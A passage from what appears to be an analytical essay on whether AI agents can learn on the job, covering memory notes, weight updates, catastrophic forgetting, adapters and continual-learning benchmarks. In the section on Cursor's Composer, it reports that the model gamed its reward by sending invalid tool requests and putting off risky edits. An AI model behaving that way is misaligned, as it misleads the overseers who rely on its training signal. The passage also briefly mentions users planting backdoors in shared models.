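Quintero told Every that they got 85% of the way there three times and had to start again. She now spends about an hour a week collecting information. If she and Agarwal had both worked on Claudie full time for those two weeks, saving 12 hours a week would recover their time in about three months. This estimate excludes the AI bill and later repairs, and Every has an interest in the story because it sells this kind of help. Still, Every's *What I Learned Onboarding Our AI Project Manager* (2026) reports that Claudie was in regular use two months later, though it describes getting Claudie up to speed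 as "harder than hiring a human".

People did nearly all the teaching. Quintero knew what a good dashboard looked like, and Agarwal worked out why each design failed. When Claudie makes a mistake, Quintero adds the missing context to a command or file for next time. This is the coaching over time that Patel said he couldn't find a way to do. It does carry lessons forward, but the work accumulates. When Every (2026) gave each employee an agent, the agents needed "constant upkeep", and the company decided to move to shared agents with defined jobs.

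### Can notes replace learning?

The software developer Hunter Jay thinks models could take over this note-writing. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, published in February 2026, Jay argues that memory and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short memories, which would stay in its context window permanently, and detailed documentation, which it would look up when needed.

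Suppose a context window holds a million tokens and the agent keeps half of it free for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each, the other half will fill up in 50 days. Jay expects the developer to have released a better model by then, which can inherit the memories and shorten them. If the agent wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. What the agent learns on the job stays in text, and its general ability improves with each new model.

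At Astra's standard rate, 500,000 tokens of memories would add $5 to every request, before any discount for repeated text, so a firm would want to keep far fewer memories than the window allows.

Jay admits that current notes aren't very good. To write a useful one, a model has to judge what it knows that a fresh session wouldn't, and how that session will interpret the note. He proposes training models to do this. The developer would have a model write notes after a task, give them to new sessions working on similar and different tasks, and reward the model according to how well those sessions do, with a penalty for longer notes. Jay hasn't tried this, but Salle and colleagues report that the company Cursor already does something similar by training its Composer model to summarise its own work during reinforcement learning.

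The hard case is know-how that people can't write down, which is also the point of Patel's saxophone example. A reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* objected that a model can pick up the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play like the best humans that way. Jay replied that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, so that it would play better in each new session. That should work for mistakes the model can explain, but strong players often see a good move before they can say why it is good. Chess books have offered sound advice for centuries, and reading them isn't enough to make someone a grandmaster.

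But few office jobs demand anything like that from a model that is already competent. Memory can contain examples as well as rules. A host who can't describe his taste can still leave fifty clips he chose and fifty he rejected, and a model might infer some of his taste from them. The clips would take up a lot of space, and the model would have to generalise well from a hundred examples, which Sutskever and Greenblatt think models do worse than people.

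Jay is probably right about work like Claudie's, where a capable model mainly needs facts, preferences and procedures. He is less convincing about jobs that require a new skill, such as fluency in a theory that the team is still inventing. A model can look up the theory's definitions in its notes and still reason with them slowly and clumsily. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that changing a model's weights could let it form new abstractions, as a person does after months of working with a theory.

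## Learning inside the weights

At least one company already changes a model's weights while customers are using it. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its coding model, Composer. It turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights by reinforcement learning, and tests the new version before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. A live comparison with real users showed small gains, with the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rising by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies falling by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier used a similar method on its code-completion model, which then made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

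Composer also learned to score well without working better. Cursor at first threw out examples that contained an invalid tool request, so Composer began sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers caught both problems and changed the rewards. A small firm with its own learning agent might have nobody to catch such problems.

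Composer learns what suits a large number of programmers. A drop-in worker would have to learn from one employer, whose feedback is much scarcer and often unclear. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested a setup closer to the drop-in worker's, using two small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion weights). Each day a model did 30 tasks for simulated users, mostly shopping on a practice website. Each night, training updated a small set of added weights, using only the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran the experiment 127 times, and some runs lasted a simulated year.

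When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried a separate model that judged each attempt by the user's reaction. One version counted polite thanks as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed about as well as runs trained on the true results. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 this version was no better than self-judgement. In customer-service tasks, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the job, 80% of the accepted lessons were failed attempts for which the customer had thanked the agent.

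Those models are tiny by current standards, and a stronger one would probably judge its own work better. But it would still get misleading feedback from polite users. If a host thanks the agent for a bad cut and quietly repairs it, training on the thanks makes the next cut worse. That error is harder to undo than a mistaken note in a file, which somebody can find and delete.

### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

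Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many things. Imagine an editing model with two weights, p and q, that both start at zero. Weight p applies to every pause in a recording, and q applies only to pauses after a hard question. The model gives an ordinary pause a score of p and a pause after a hard question a score of p + q, where 0 means cut the pause and 1 means keep it.

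The host complains that the model cut a pause after a hard question, so training pushes p + q towards 1. Both weights contributed equally to the mistake, so training raises both to 0.5. The model now keeps the pause the host wanted, but it also scores every ordinary pause at 0.5, up from the correct score of 0.

The standard training rule, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses to explain forgetting, allows this to happen:

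θ_new = θ_old − η∇L_B(θ_old).

Here θ stands for the weights, L_B is the error on the new task, ∇L_B is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the step size. The rule doesn't include the error on the old task, so nothing in the rule prevents that error from rising.

In this example, p = 0 and q = 1 would satisfy the host completely, and training would reach those values if each round also included some ordinary pauses. Researchers call this replay. It works, but the developer has to include more and more old material as the model gains experience, and may not have kept that material or be allowed to use it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces knowledge of the problem to experiments in 1989.

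### Changing fewer weights

A popular way to limit the damage is to leave the original weights alone and train a small addition, called an adapter. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The training examples are the same as for any other method, but only B and A change. A firm that doesn't like the result can remove the adapter and have the original model back.

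But the model can still forget while the adapter is in use. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on a different set of factual questions. Training all the weights cut its score by 89%, while LoRA cut it by 71%.

Their own method cut the score by only 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. They replaced one layer in the middle of the model with a memory of a million slots, and the model reads only a few of these for each token. For each new fact, the method updates only the 500 slots that the model reads often for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. In the two-weight example, this would mean changing q and leaving p alone.

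Lin and colleagues tested facts, which may be the easiest case. It is much less clear that an editor's sense of timing would be stored in a few memory slots that other work rarely uses. Their model also had its memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already trained models and again finds little forgetting, whereas training all the weights badly damaged the model's reasoning.

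### Learning from the model's own attempts

The way a model learns also affects how much it forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy answers that somebody else wrote. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. When both methods had reached the same level on the new task, reinforcement learning had damaged the model's other abilities much less.

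Their explanation is that a task usually has many good answers, and reinforcement learning tends to settle on those closest to what the model already does. Copying can pull the model a long way from its old habits for no benefit. They measured the distance with the KL divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)],

where π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to question x, π(y|x) is the trained model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when training has changed nothing. Measured on the new task, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. In the image network, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. So the distance seems to matter more than the method.

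Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but an employer is more likely to have examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn from examples without simply copying them. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's answer, while the student is given only the question and writes its own answer. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. For a video editor, the expert's answer could be the host's own cut of the same footage.

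In one experiment, the model learned about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. It got 89% of the answers completely right, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. A model with the right article in its context window scored 91% and 100%, so learning facts this way had no advantage over good retrieval.

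The results on skills matter more for a drop-in worker. With self-distillation, one model learned three skills in turn, in science, tool use and medicine, and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from text in its context. A model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. That is encouraging for the much larger models that firms use now.

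Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, apply the same idea to ordinary conversations. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model looks at its own answer again with the complaint in view, and each token gets a score:

score = log[π(token | conversation, complaint) / π(token | conversation)].

Training lowers the probability of tokens with negative scores, which here are the unwanted words after "yes". After training on 14,000 real conversations, a model with 8 billion weights improved on all five tests. A smaller model improved a lot at following users' wishes but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult prompts, most of them in mathematics and coding.

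Self-distillation has done less well over longer training sequences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Self-distillation learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics compared with 44.7% for reinforcement learning. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below where it started. A version with a rapidly changing teacher collapsed almost completely. Reinforcement learning finished above the original model in every category.

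They think the trouble comes from giving the student a target for every token, because it then copies the teacher's phrasing and formatting along with the skill. The two results don't contradict each other, because their method learned from feedback and solutions, while the more successful experiment used a chosen expert example for each question. But three or four skills are far fewer than a worker learns over a career.

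Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found serious forgetting when models learned a varied series of recent tasks with images, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They suspect that earlier tests showed less forgetting partly because the models had already seen similar material. They also argue that the distance measured on the new task predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are alike. A firm that moved its agent from invoices to customer complaints could therefore get little warning that the agent was forgetting its earlier work. Their remedy, which needs no old data, finds the weights that changed most in earlier training and discourages changes to them in later training.

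### The overhang argument

Some researchers prefer to change how the model is built. Titans, a design from Google, includes a memory network that adjusts its own weights as the model reads, with larger changes for surprising material. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) extends this idea in a design called Hope, whose blocks of weights update at different speeds so that the fast ones can learn new material while the slow ones retain lasting knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a method that periodically moves new learning from a fast, fragile memory into more stable weights.

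*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, which appeared at the start of 2026, uses Titans and Hope as its main evidence. It argues that models already have two superhuman memories, the knowledge in their weights and the text in their context window, but no way to carry what they learn in context into their weights. If researchers found a way, models with expert knowledge could also accumulate experience, and their abilities might jump. The overhang is the difference between what models can do now and what they could do with this addition.

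In the most striking result it describes, a model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang from materials in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, adding the second language made the model much worse at the first. A model with memory blocks that update at three speeds did nearly as well as one that had studied only one language.

The argument gives a good reason to expect a large effect if the method works at scale, but there is little evidence that it will. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch with the Hope design had 1.3 billion weights, and they tested the blocks in an existing model with 8 billion. A reader of the essay also pointed out that developers have hardly any training data in which somebody fails, gets feedback and improves, so even a suitable design might never learn how to learn. The connection also seems to have been less close than the essay suggested.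 The frontier agents that *Continual Learning Exam* tested in October 2026 all ran with fixed weights, and anything they learned was in the harness.

### Whose weights change

A company selling an agent that learns could update one model from everybody's work, keep separate weights for each customer, or let many copies learn separately and then merge them.

Cursor updates one model for all its users, so each improvement reaches everyone and the company has only one new version to test. But this requires permission to train on customers' sessions, and a bank may well refuse because models sometimes repeat material from their training data. Patel expects AI companies to subsidise customers who agree and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who don't.

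A shared model can also learn something from one user that is wrong for most others. One host's love of long pauses, for example, shouldn't affect a news programme. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) therefore tries to limit each lesson to the conditions that the user's feedback supports. Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. Patel worries that users could teach a shared model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. According to Transformer, even well-meaning users could eventually make the model lose its original training.

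If each customer has separate weights, what the model learns from one isn't shared with the others. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram wants to put a team's knowledge into the model's weights so that the model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory, is one of Engram's founders. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

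The data rights are simpler here, but the contract still has to settle who owns the trained weights and what happens when someone asks the firm to delete their personal data. Removing the data's influence from a network is harder than deleting a file. Stability is a bigger problem than in a shared model, because each copy learns from much less feedback and the seller has thousands of versions to test.

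*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that testing, more than computing, is the main cost of learning after release. A model's benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so none of them strictly applies once those weights change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests. Patel would replace the single check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. Firms don't retest employees every time they learn something, but managers have a lot of experience with how people change and very little with how networks do.

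Merging the copies would, in principle, give every customer everything the copies had learned. The simplest method is to average their weights. In the editing example, suppose one firm's copy learns to keep pauses after hard questions (q = 1), while another's learns to keep pauses after jokes, using a third weight (j = 1). Averaging sets both weights to 0.5, so the merged model has only half-learned each lesson. Adding the changes together would preserve both in full. But if the second firm's copy has also learned to cut pauses after hard questions (q = −1), the two changes to q cancel whether the company adds or averages. Real networks have billions of weights, and nobody can easily tell which changes conflict.

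Patel thinks merging may be technically harder than updating one customer's weights but expects somebody to solve it. Merging also raises a question of consent, because even if the raw conversations stay with each customer, what the copy learned from them would be shared and might help a competitor. The company would also have to check that one customer's copy hadn't introduced a backdoor into everyone's model.

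### What separate weights cost to run

The hardware has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. One reading can serve many sequences (separate streams of text) at once, so providers group users to spread the cost. In August 2026, Patel estimated that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences to make full use of the hardware. A customer with its own weights would have to supply them all itself. Patel thought a lone user might get less than a hundredth of the normal efficiency.

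The penalty is less than the full 2,400 because DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. If one sequence needs an eighth of them, the hardware has to read only that eighth, and serving a lone user costs about 300 times as much as it would at full efficiency. With 240 sequences, nearly all the weights are in use, and each sequence costs about ten times as much as it would at full efficiency.

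Few firms could avoid the penalty. An employee with two agents, each generating text a quarter of the time, accounts for half a sequence on average, so a firm would need 4,800 such employees to reach 2,400 sequences. Some smaller firms could still afford the penalty. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that companies pay more than $200,000 for a senior engineer. If an agent's computing costs $1,000 a year on shared weights, a hundredfold penalty raises that to $100,000, which is worth paying if the agent can do the engineer's whole job but not if it only tidies transcripts.

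Patel applies his estimate only to customers who need a full set of weights, and adapters remove most of the penalty. For any input x,

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

W is the same for everyone, so the hardware can calculate Wx for all the customers together and then add each customer's small correction. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a related method that stores about 32,000 numbers for each user and can update them as feedback arrives, without changing the shared model. For 2,400 users, that is 77 million numbers, or about 0.01% of DeepSeek V3's 671 billion weights. Even if each user had a thousand times as many, the hardware would have only about 11% more to read. Switching between adapters adds some work, but far less than a hundredfold increase.

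Adapters could also be cheaper than notes. Each request costs more as notes accumulate, but an adapter stays the same size however much the agent learns.

The small adapter's fixed size also limits how much new knowledge it can hold. Lin and colleagues note that earlier research found LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less. An adapter can probably hold a host's preferences or a firm's house style, but nobody has yet shown that it can hold what an employee learns in several years, or that a model can go on learning for that long without getting worse.

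## Do agents get better with practice?

An employer can find out whether an agent learns without knowing if it keeps its lessons in notes or in its weights. The employer needs to check whether the agent's earlier work makes its later work better, which an ordinary test score doesn't measure. Suppose one agent that edits interviews makes good cuts 90% of the time both on its first day and a month later, while another goes from 50% to 70%. The first agent is still the better editor, even though only the second agent's score rose. That rise may not be due to learning either, because the later interviews may have been easier to edit.

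Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate learning from starting ability by running each agent twice on the same problems. In one run the agent keeps its history. In the other it starts afresh on every problem. They call the difference the gain:

gain = score with history − score without history.

A hard problem is hard in both runs, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. To compare different kinds of work, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

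normalised gain = (average score with history − average score without it) / (maximum score − average score without it).

In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews whose tables have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. If it needs 12 queries on average without its history and 6 with it, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The normalised gain is that rise of 0.4 divided by the 0.8 between its initial score and the maximum of 1, or 50%.

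Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history in the context window, gained the most of the 12 systems tested, averaging 25.4% over six kinds of work. The more capable Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% in the same set-up. Google's small, cheap Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 6.2%. The margins of error are wide, but more capable models clearly didn't always gain more from practice.

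The best system learned quickly in sales forecasting, where the benefit appeared by the third problem. It gained almost nothing in poker, disease studies or work on a codebase. The codebase result may be less worrying than it looks, since an agent with no history can usually reread the code.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that specialised memory systems do worse than keeping the whole history. That is true of ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. It gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. But Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, almost exactly what the same model gained from its full history at about the same price. The sequences also contain only tens of problems, so keeping everything is easier than it would be in a job. In *SCLATE* (2026), where agents worked through 30 simulated workdays, all ten models did better with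 every memory set-up than with no memory, though no single system was best for every model.

### Keeping, adapting and transferring

Halfway through the database questions, Asawa and colleagues rename tables and change the format of some columns. An agent must then discard some of what it has learned and keep the rest, so they split the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only what it learned before. Plasticity is the gain on later problems, as the agent gets feedback under the new conditions.

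Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well. Systems that kept the full history generally adapted faster, but GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so its gain came from repeating similar problems. Many agents also drew a wrong conclusion early and kept using it after feedback showed it was wrong. An employer would find that worse than an agent with no memory, which doesn't carry its mistakes into later tasks.

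*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer, the extent to which doing one task helps with a different one. It compares sequences designed to let the agent reuse parts of an earlier solution, evidence or a way of working with ordinary sequences, where earlier work isn't guaranteed to be useful. The ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, which casts doubt on any test that only strings together unrelated tasks. On tasks from outside the sequence, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse.

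*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains how such tests can locate a failure. The first pass through the tasks shows whether the agent acquires anything. A run with its memory frozen shows whether it can reuse what it stored. New tasks show whether the lesson transfers. An editing agent could pass the first two checks by recording the host's complaint about a cut pause and fixing that interview, then fail the third by cutting a similar pause in the next interview.

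### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether agents would improve at a task they almost certainly hadn't seen in training. The agents repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure game about exploring a wilderness. The player builds a deck of 24 cards and pursues up to 21 objectives over five in-game days, which takes a person two to four hours.

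The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes. They played 10 or 30 games, and only the last fifth counted. Over 30 games, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player reached. Newer models scored higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

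The agents made fairly basic mistakes. They went after objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were damaging them, and they still did this after practice. In this game, damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight.

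The models also experimented very little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Yet each model used the same type in at least half of its practice games, and one model never tried another. People given 24 practice games that didn't count would probably use some of them to test other decks.

Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. It added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although Epoch AI compared it to an answer key. The gain was small partly because of the guide itself. On 27 July, Epoch AI replaced it with one that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, which raised scores more. So the agents could follow good instructions that they couldn't have written themselves, much as *SkillsBench* found with skills.

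The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes an audit that Epoch AI commissioned from Generality Labs. The auditors found that the agents' notes contradicted themselves and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, because it wants to measure whether agents can keep good notes unprompted. That is the right thing to measure for a drop-in worker, but a firm willing to build its own harness might get more out of the same model.

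Epoch AI also adopted a better measure of learning. An agent plays ten games, and Epoch AI takes the better of the last two scores. In a separate run, the agent plays only two games and must do its best immediately, and Epoch AI again takes the better score. The learning score is the difference between the two results. Because each result comes from two games, a lucky game is equally likely to raise either one.

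At the time of the audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the eight extra games in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three, so the July headline is out of date. Epoch AI found that more capable models take better notes, and *ContinualSkillBench* found that stronger models benefit more reliably from maintaining written skills. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game tests in September because the additional games had made little difference, so it isn't clear whether Opus 5.5 would have kept improving.

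### Whether finding a winning card is learning

GPT-6 Astra's score jumped for a different reason. It found a way to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full effect. The best player in Epoch AI's study of 13 people completed all 21 objectives and had also relied on the card. On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from all the reference materials.

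Epoch AI reasonably banned one card because it let Astra skip much of the fatigue management, route planning and deck building that Epoch wanted to test. Removing the card made no significant difference for several other leading models.

But Astra may still have learned the card's value from practice, by playing several games, noticing how much trouble the card saved and building later decks around it. If it instead recognized the card's potential by reading the database before the first game, that was reasoning, and it would have done nearly as well in the two-game run. Comparing Astra's learning scores with and without the card would help to distinguish the two.

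An employer would care less about the distinction. An analyst who discovers that one spreadsheet function replaces a day of work has helped the firm, and nobody will ban the function. But such a discovery may be useless once conditions change. An agent that has learned only about the card has to start again without it, whereas one that has learned to limit fatigue can still use that skill with a different deck.

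### Twelve hours on one task

A week after Epoch AI's first results, the Chinese company ByteDance published much more encouraging results, some from the same models. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), agents worked on each of 134 tasks for at least 12 hours. The tasks included software, scientific analysis, optimisation problems, mathematical proofs, games and office work in fields such as finance and law. The researchers estimate that a human expert would need 57 hours for the average task.

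Averaged over all the tasks, the agents' scores rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A formula called a log-sigmoid describes the curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

S(t) is the agent's best score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β determines how sharply the score rises. With a ceiling of 54.6, a halfway time of 48 minutes and a β of 1, the curve comes close to the published averages for Opus 4.8.

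| Hours of work | Opus 4.8's average score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.5 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.2 |

With these numbers, another 12 hours would add less than two points.

The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as many small parts that help to unlock each other. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent already has. Progress is slow when x is small, because the agent has little to build on, and slow again when x is near 1, because little is left. Harder parts also take much longer to find, so they measure time on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one equal step. This gives

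dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x), and therefore x/(1 − x) = (t/t_mid)^β.

When β is 1, doubling the time doubles the ratio of what the agent has achieved to what remains. In the example, the ratio is 1 to 1 after 48 minutes, 2 to 1 after 96 minutes and 4 to 1 after 192.

The fit is excellent, but other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the fit is only weak evidence for the explanation. Scores on individual tasks stay level for hours and then jump, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many tasks.

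A more serious problem is that S(t) records the best score so far, so an agent that learned nothing could still raise it by making enough attempts. The researchers checked for this on 17 tasks with Opus 4.8, comparing one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each started from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1. Experience therefore added about seven points, although some of that gain came from still having the half-finished work on disk.

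The researchers also compared models released since September 2025 on 18 tasks where their first attempts were about equally good. Learning speed, defined as the improvement over two hours, rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, which came out 221 days later. A line through the leading models gives a doubling about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' attempts improved on the previous best, so they weren't simply submitting more attempts.

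Still, calling this learning speed overstates what it shows. A better programmer fixes more in two hours than a worse one even if they learn equally fast, and equal first attempts don't rule out that explanation. The doubling also can't continue for long, because the maximum score is 100.

### Why the two results differ

ByteDance and Epoch AI both tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the difference must come mostly from what the agents had to do. In most *EdgeBench* tasks, the agent improves one piece of work. Its code or analysis stays in the folder, so each good change remains even if the agent forgets why it made it. In Earthborne Rangers, the board is cleared after every game, so the agent carries only what it has learned into the next one.

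The agents in ByteDance's tests also got far more feedback. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It could submit an attempt every two minutes and get separate scores for different parts. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours. Only 27 of them noticeably raised its best score, but together they took it from 42.8 to 67.0. One of the biggest jumps came after the separate scores showed that its estimates of the black holes' motion were the weakest part. In the board game, by contrast, the agents had to discover which achievements counted, and the effects of a bad choice of deck might appear only hours later.

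Familiarity probably contributed as well, since models have trained on an enormous amount of code and science but very little about Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI took its July results as evidence that models are still limited by what they trained on. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because average scores also rose in eight *EdgeBench* games that are different in every run. The game scores were among the lower ones, with Opus 4.8 reaching 39.3 in games and 67.4 in software.

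For a job, the most important distinction is between improving a product and getting better at making similar products. An agent might spend 12 hours making one program faster and be no quicker at improving the next. Asawa and colleagues came closer to testing the second ability when they gave agents a series of different problems in one codebase, and their best system gained almost nothing from its work on earlier problems. ByteDance's results are therefore more encouraging for a firm that wants one difficult piece of work finished than for a firm that wants an employee.

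### Learning the rules of one game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn quickly without instructions. The agent has to work out the controls, rules and goal of a simple turn-based game, then use them to complete several levels. The organisers count how many actions it needs, which shows how much experience it took to learn. Patel had suggested a similar measure.

On this measure, models no longer lag behind ordinary people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the leading models understood a game's rules, they usually played about as efficiently as people. Before the test came out, its designers had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

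Astra's score depended heavily on what it could remember. In the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Another harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. At high reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Astra could evidently work out the rules, but its notes often left out information it needed.

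A person who learns an office's procedures also has to remember them weeks later. Continual-ARC, a separate experiment, tests this kind of memory in agents by bringing back small puzzles with new inputs after a gap. In *Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026), three agent harnesses running GPT-6 Luna saved almost no effort by using the memories they chose to keep. One of them retrieved its notes almost every time, but the notes contained only general advice. When the researchers told the agents to store a working program for each puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the effort that learning could have saved.

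That advice would be easy to give an agent that produces the same sales report every month, but it is much harder to say in advance what an agent should save about a client whose wishes keep changing.

### When nothing resets

Most tests give an agent a clean folder and an empty conversation for each task, but at work, files and mistakes carry over from earlier tasks. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports on *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues that turns two existing tests, one of assistant work and one of programming, into continuous sequences of tasks. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable when conversation history, files and earlier errors accumulated.

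Froger and colleagues also trained agents on whole sequences of tasks, to teach them how an early action limits what they can do later. The agents became more reliable, including on kinds of work they hadn't trained on. If the result holds up, some of the trouble comes from training models on isolated tasks, and developers could fix that part before an agent reaches an employer. Voss doesn't say how large the decline or the improvement was, so it is hard to tell how much an employer would notice.

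*LongDS-Bench* (2026) shows that resetting an agent only sometimes helps. It gave agents long data-analysis assignments and reset the working environment once along the way. The reset helped when an agent had built up a poor state, with less than 30% of the later answers right, but did harm when more than 70% were right. Agents also took fewer steps per request as the work went on, so they explored and checked less when an early error could do the most damage.

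An employer who could tell the two situations apart would reset an agent only after it had gone wrong. But someone would have to notice the error, and a drop-in worker is supposed to need no more supervision than a new colleague.

Even an agent that carries no history can get worse in a changing workplace. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents whose weights hadn't changed sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved after new tools, skills or specialist agents were added to the harness. In the worst case, adding specialist agents reduced retained performance by 34.7%. Firms add software all the time, so an agent may need to learn just to maintain its performance.

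### From practice runs to a workplace

These results are good evidence that agents can improve with experience. They improve within a single assignment when feedback is frequent, and the newest models also improve from one game to the next. They are much less reliable at deciding what to remember, discarding it when it becomes wrong and applying it to different work, and these tasks make up most of what Patel's editors do.

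Workplaces usually provide much less feedback than the tests, and practice is riskier. In Earthborne Rangers, the first eight games don't count, so an agent can lose them on purpose to see what happens. A customer-service agent can't experiment as freely, because a rude reply would upset a real customer.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work than the other tests. More than 50 industry experts wrote 120 series of assignments covering 89 professional roles. Each series has five different assignments, linked by knowledge that an agent can carry from one to the next. The agents work with nearly 24,000 real files and 19 simulated office programs. But five assignments might cover only a person's first week on the job. An agent could miss small improvements in its first five assignments that would make a large difference by its five-hundredth, or accumulate outdated notes that don't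 cause trouble until then.

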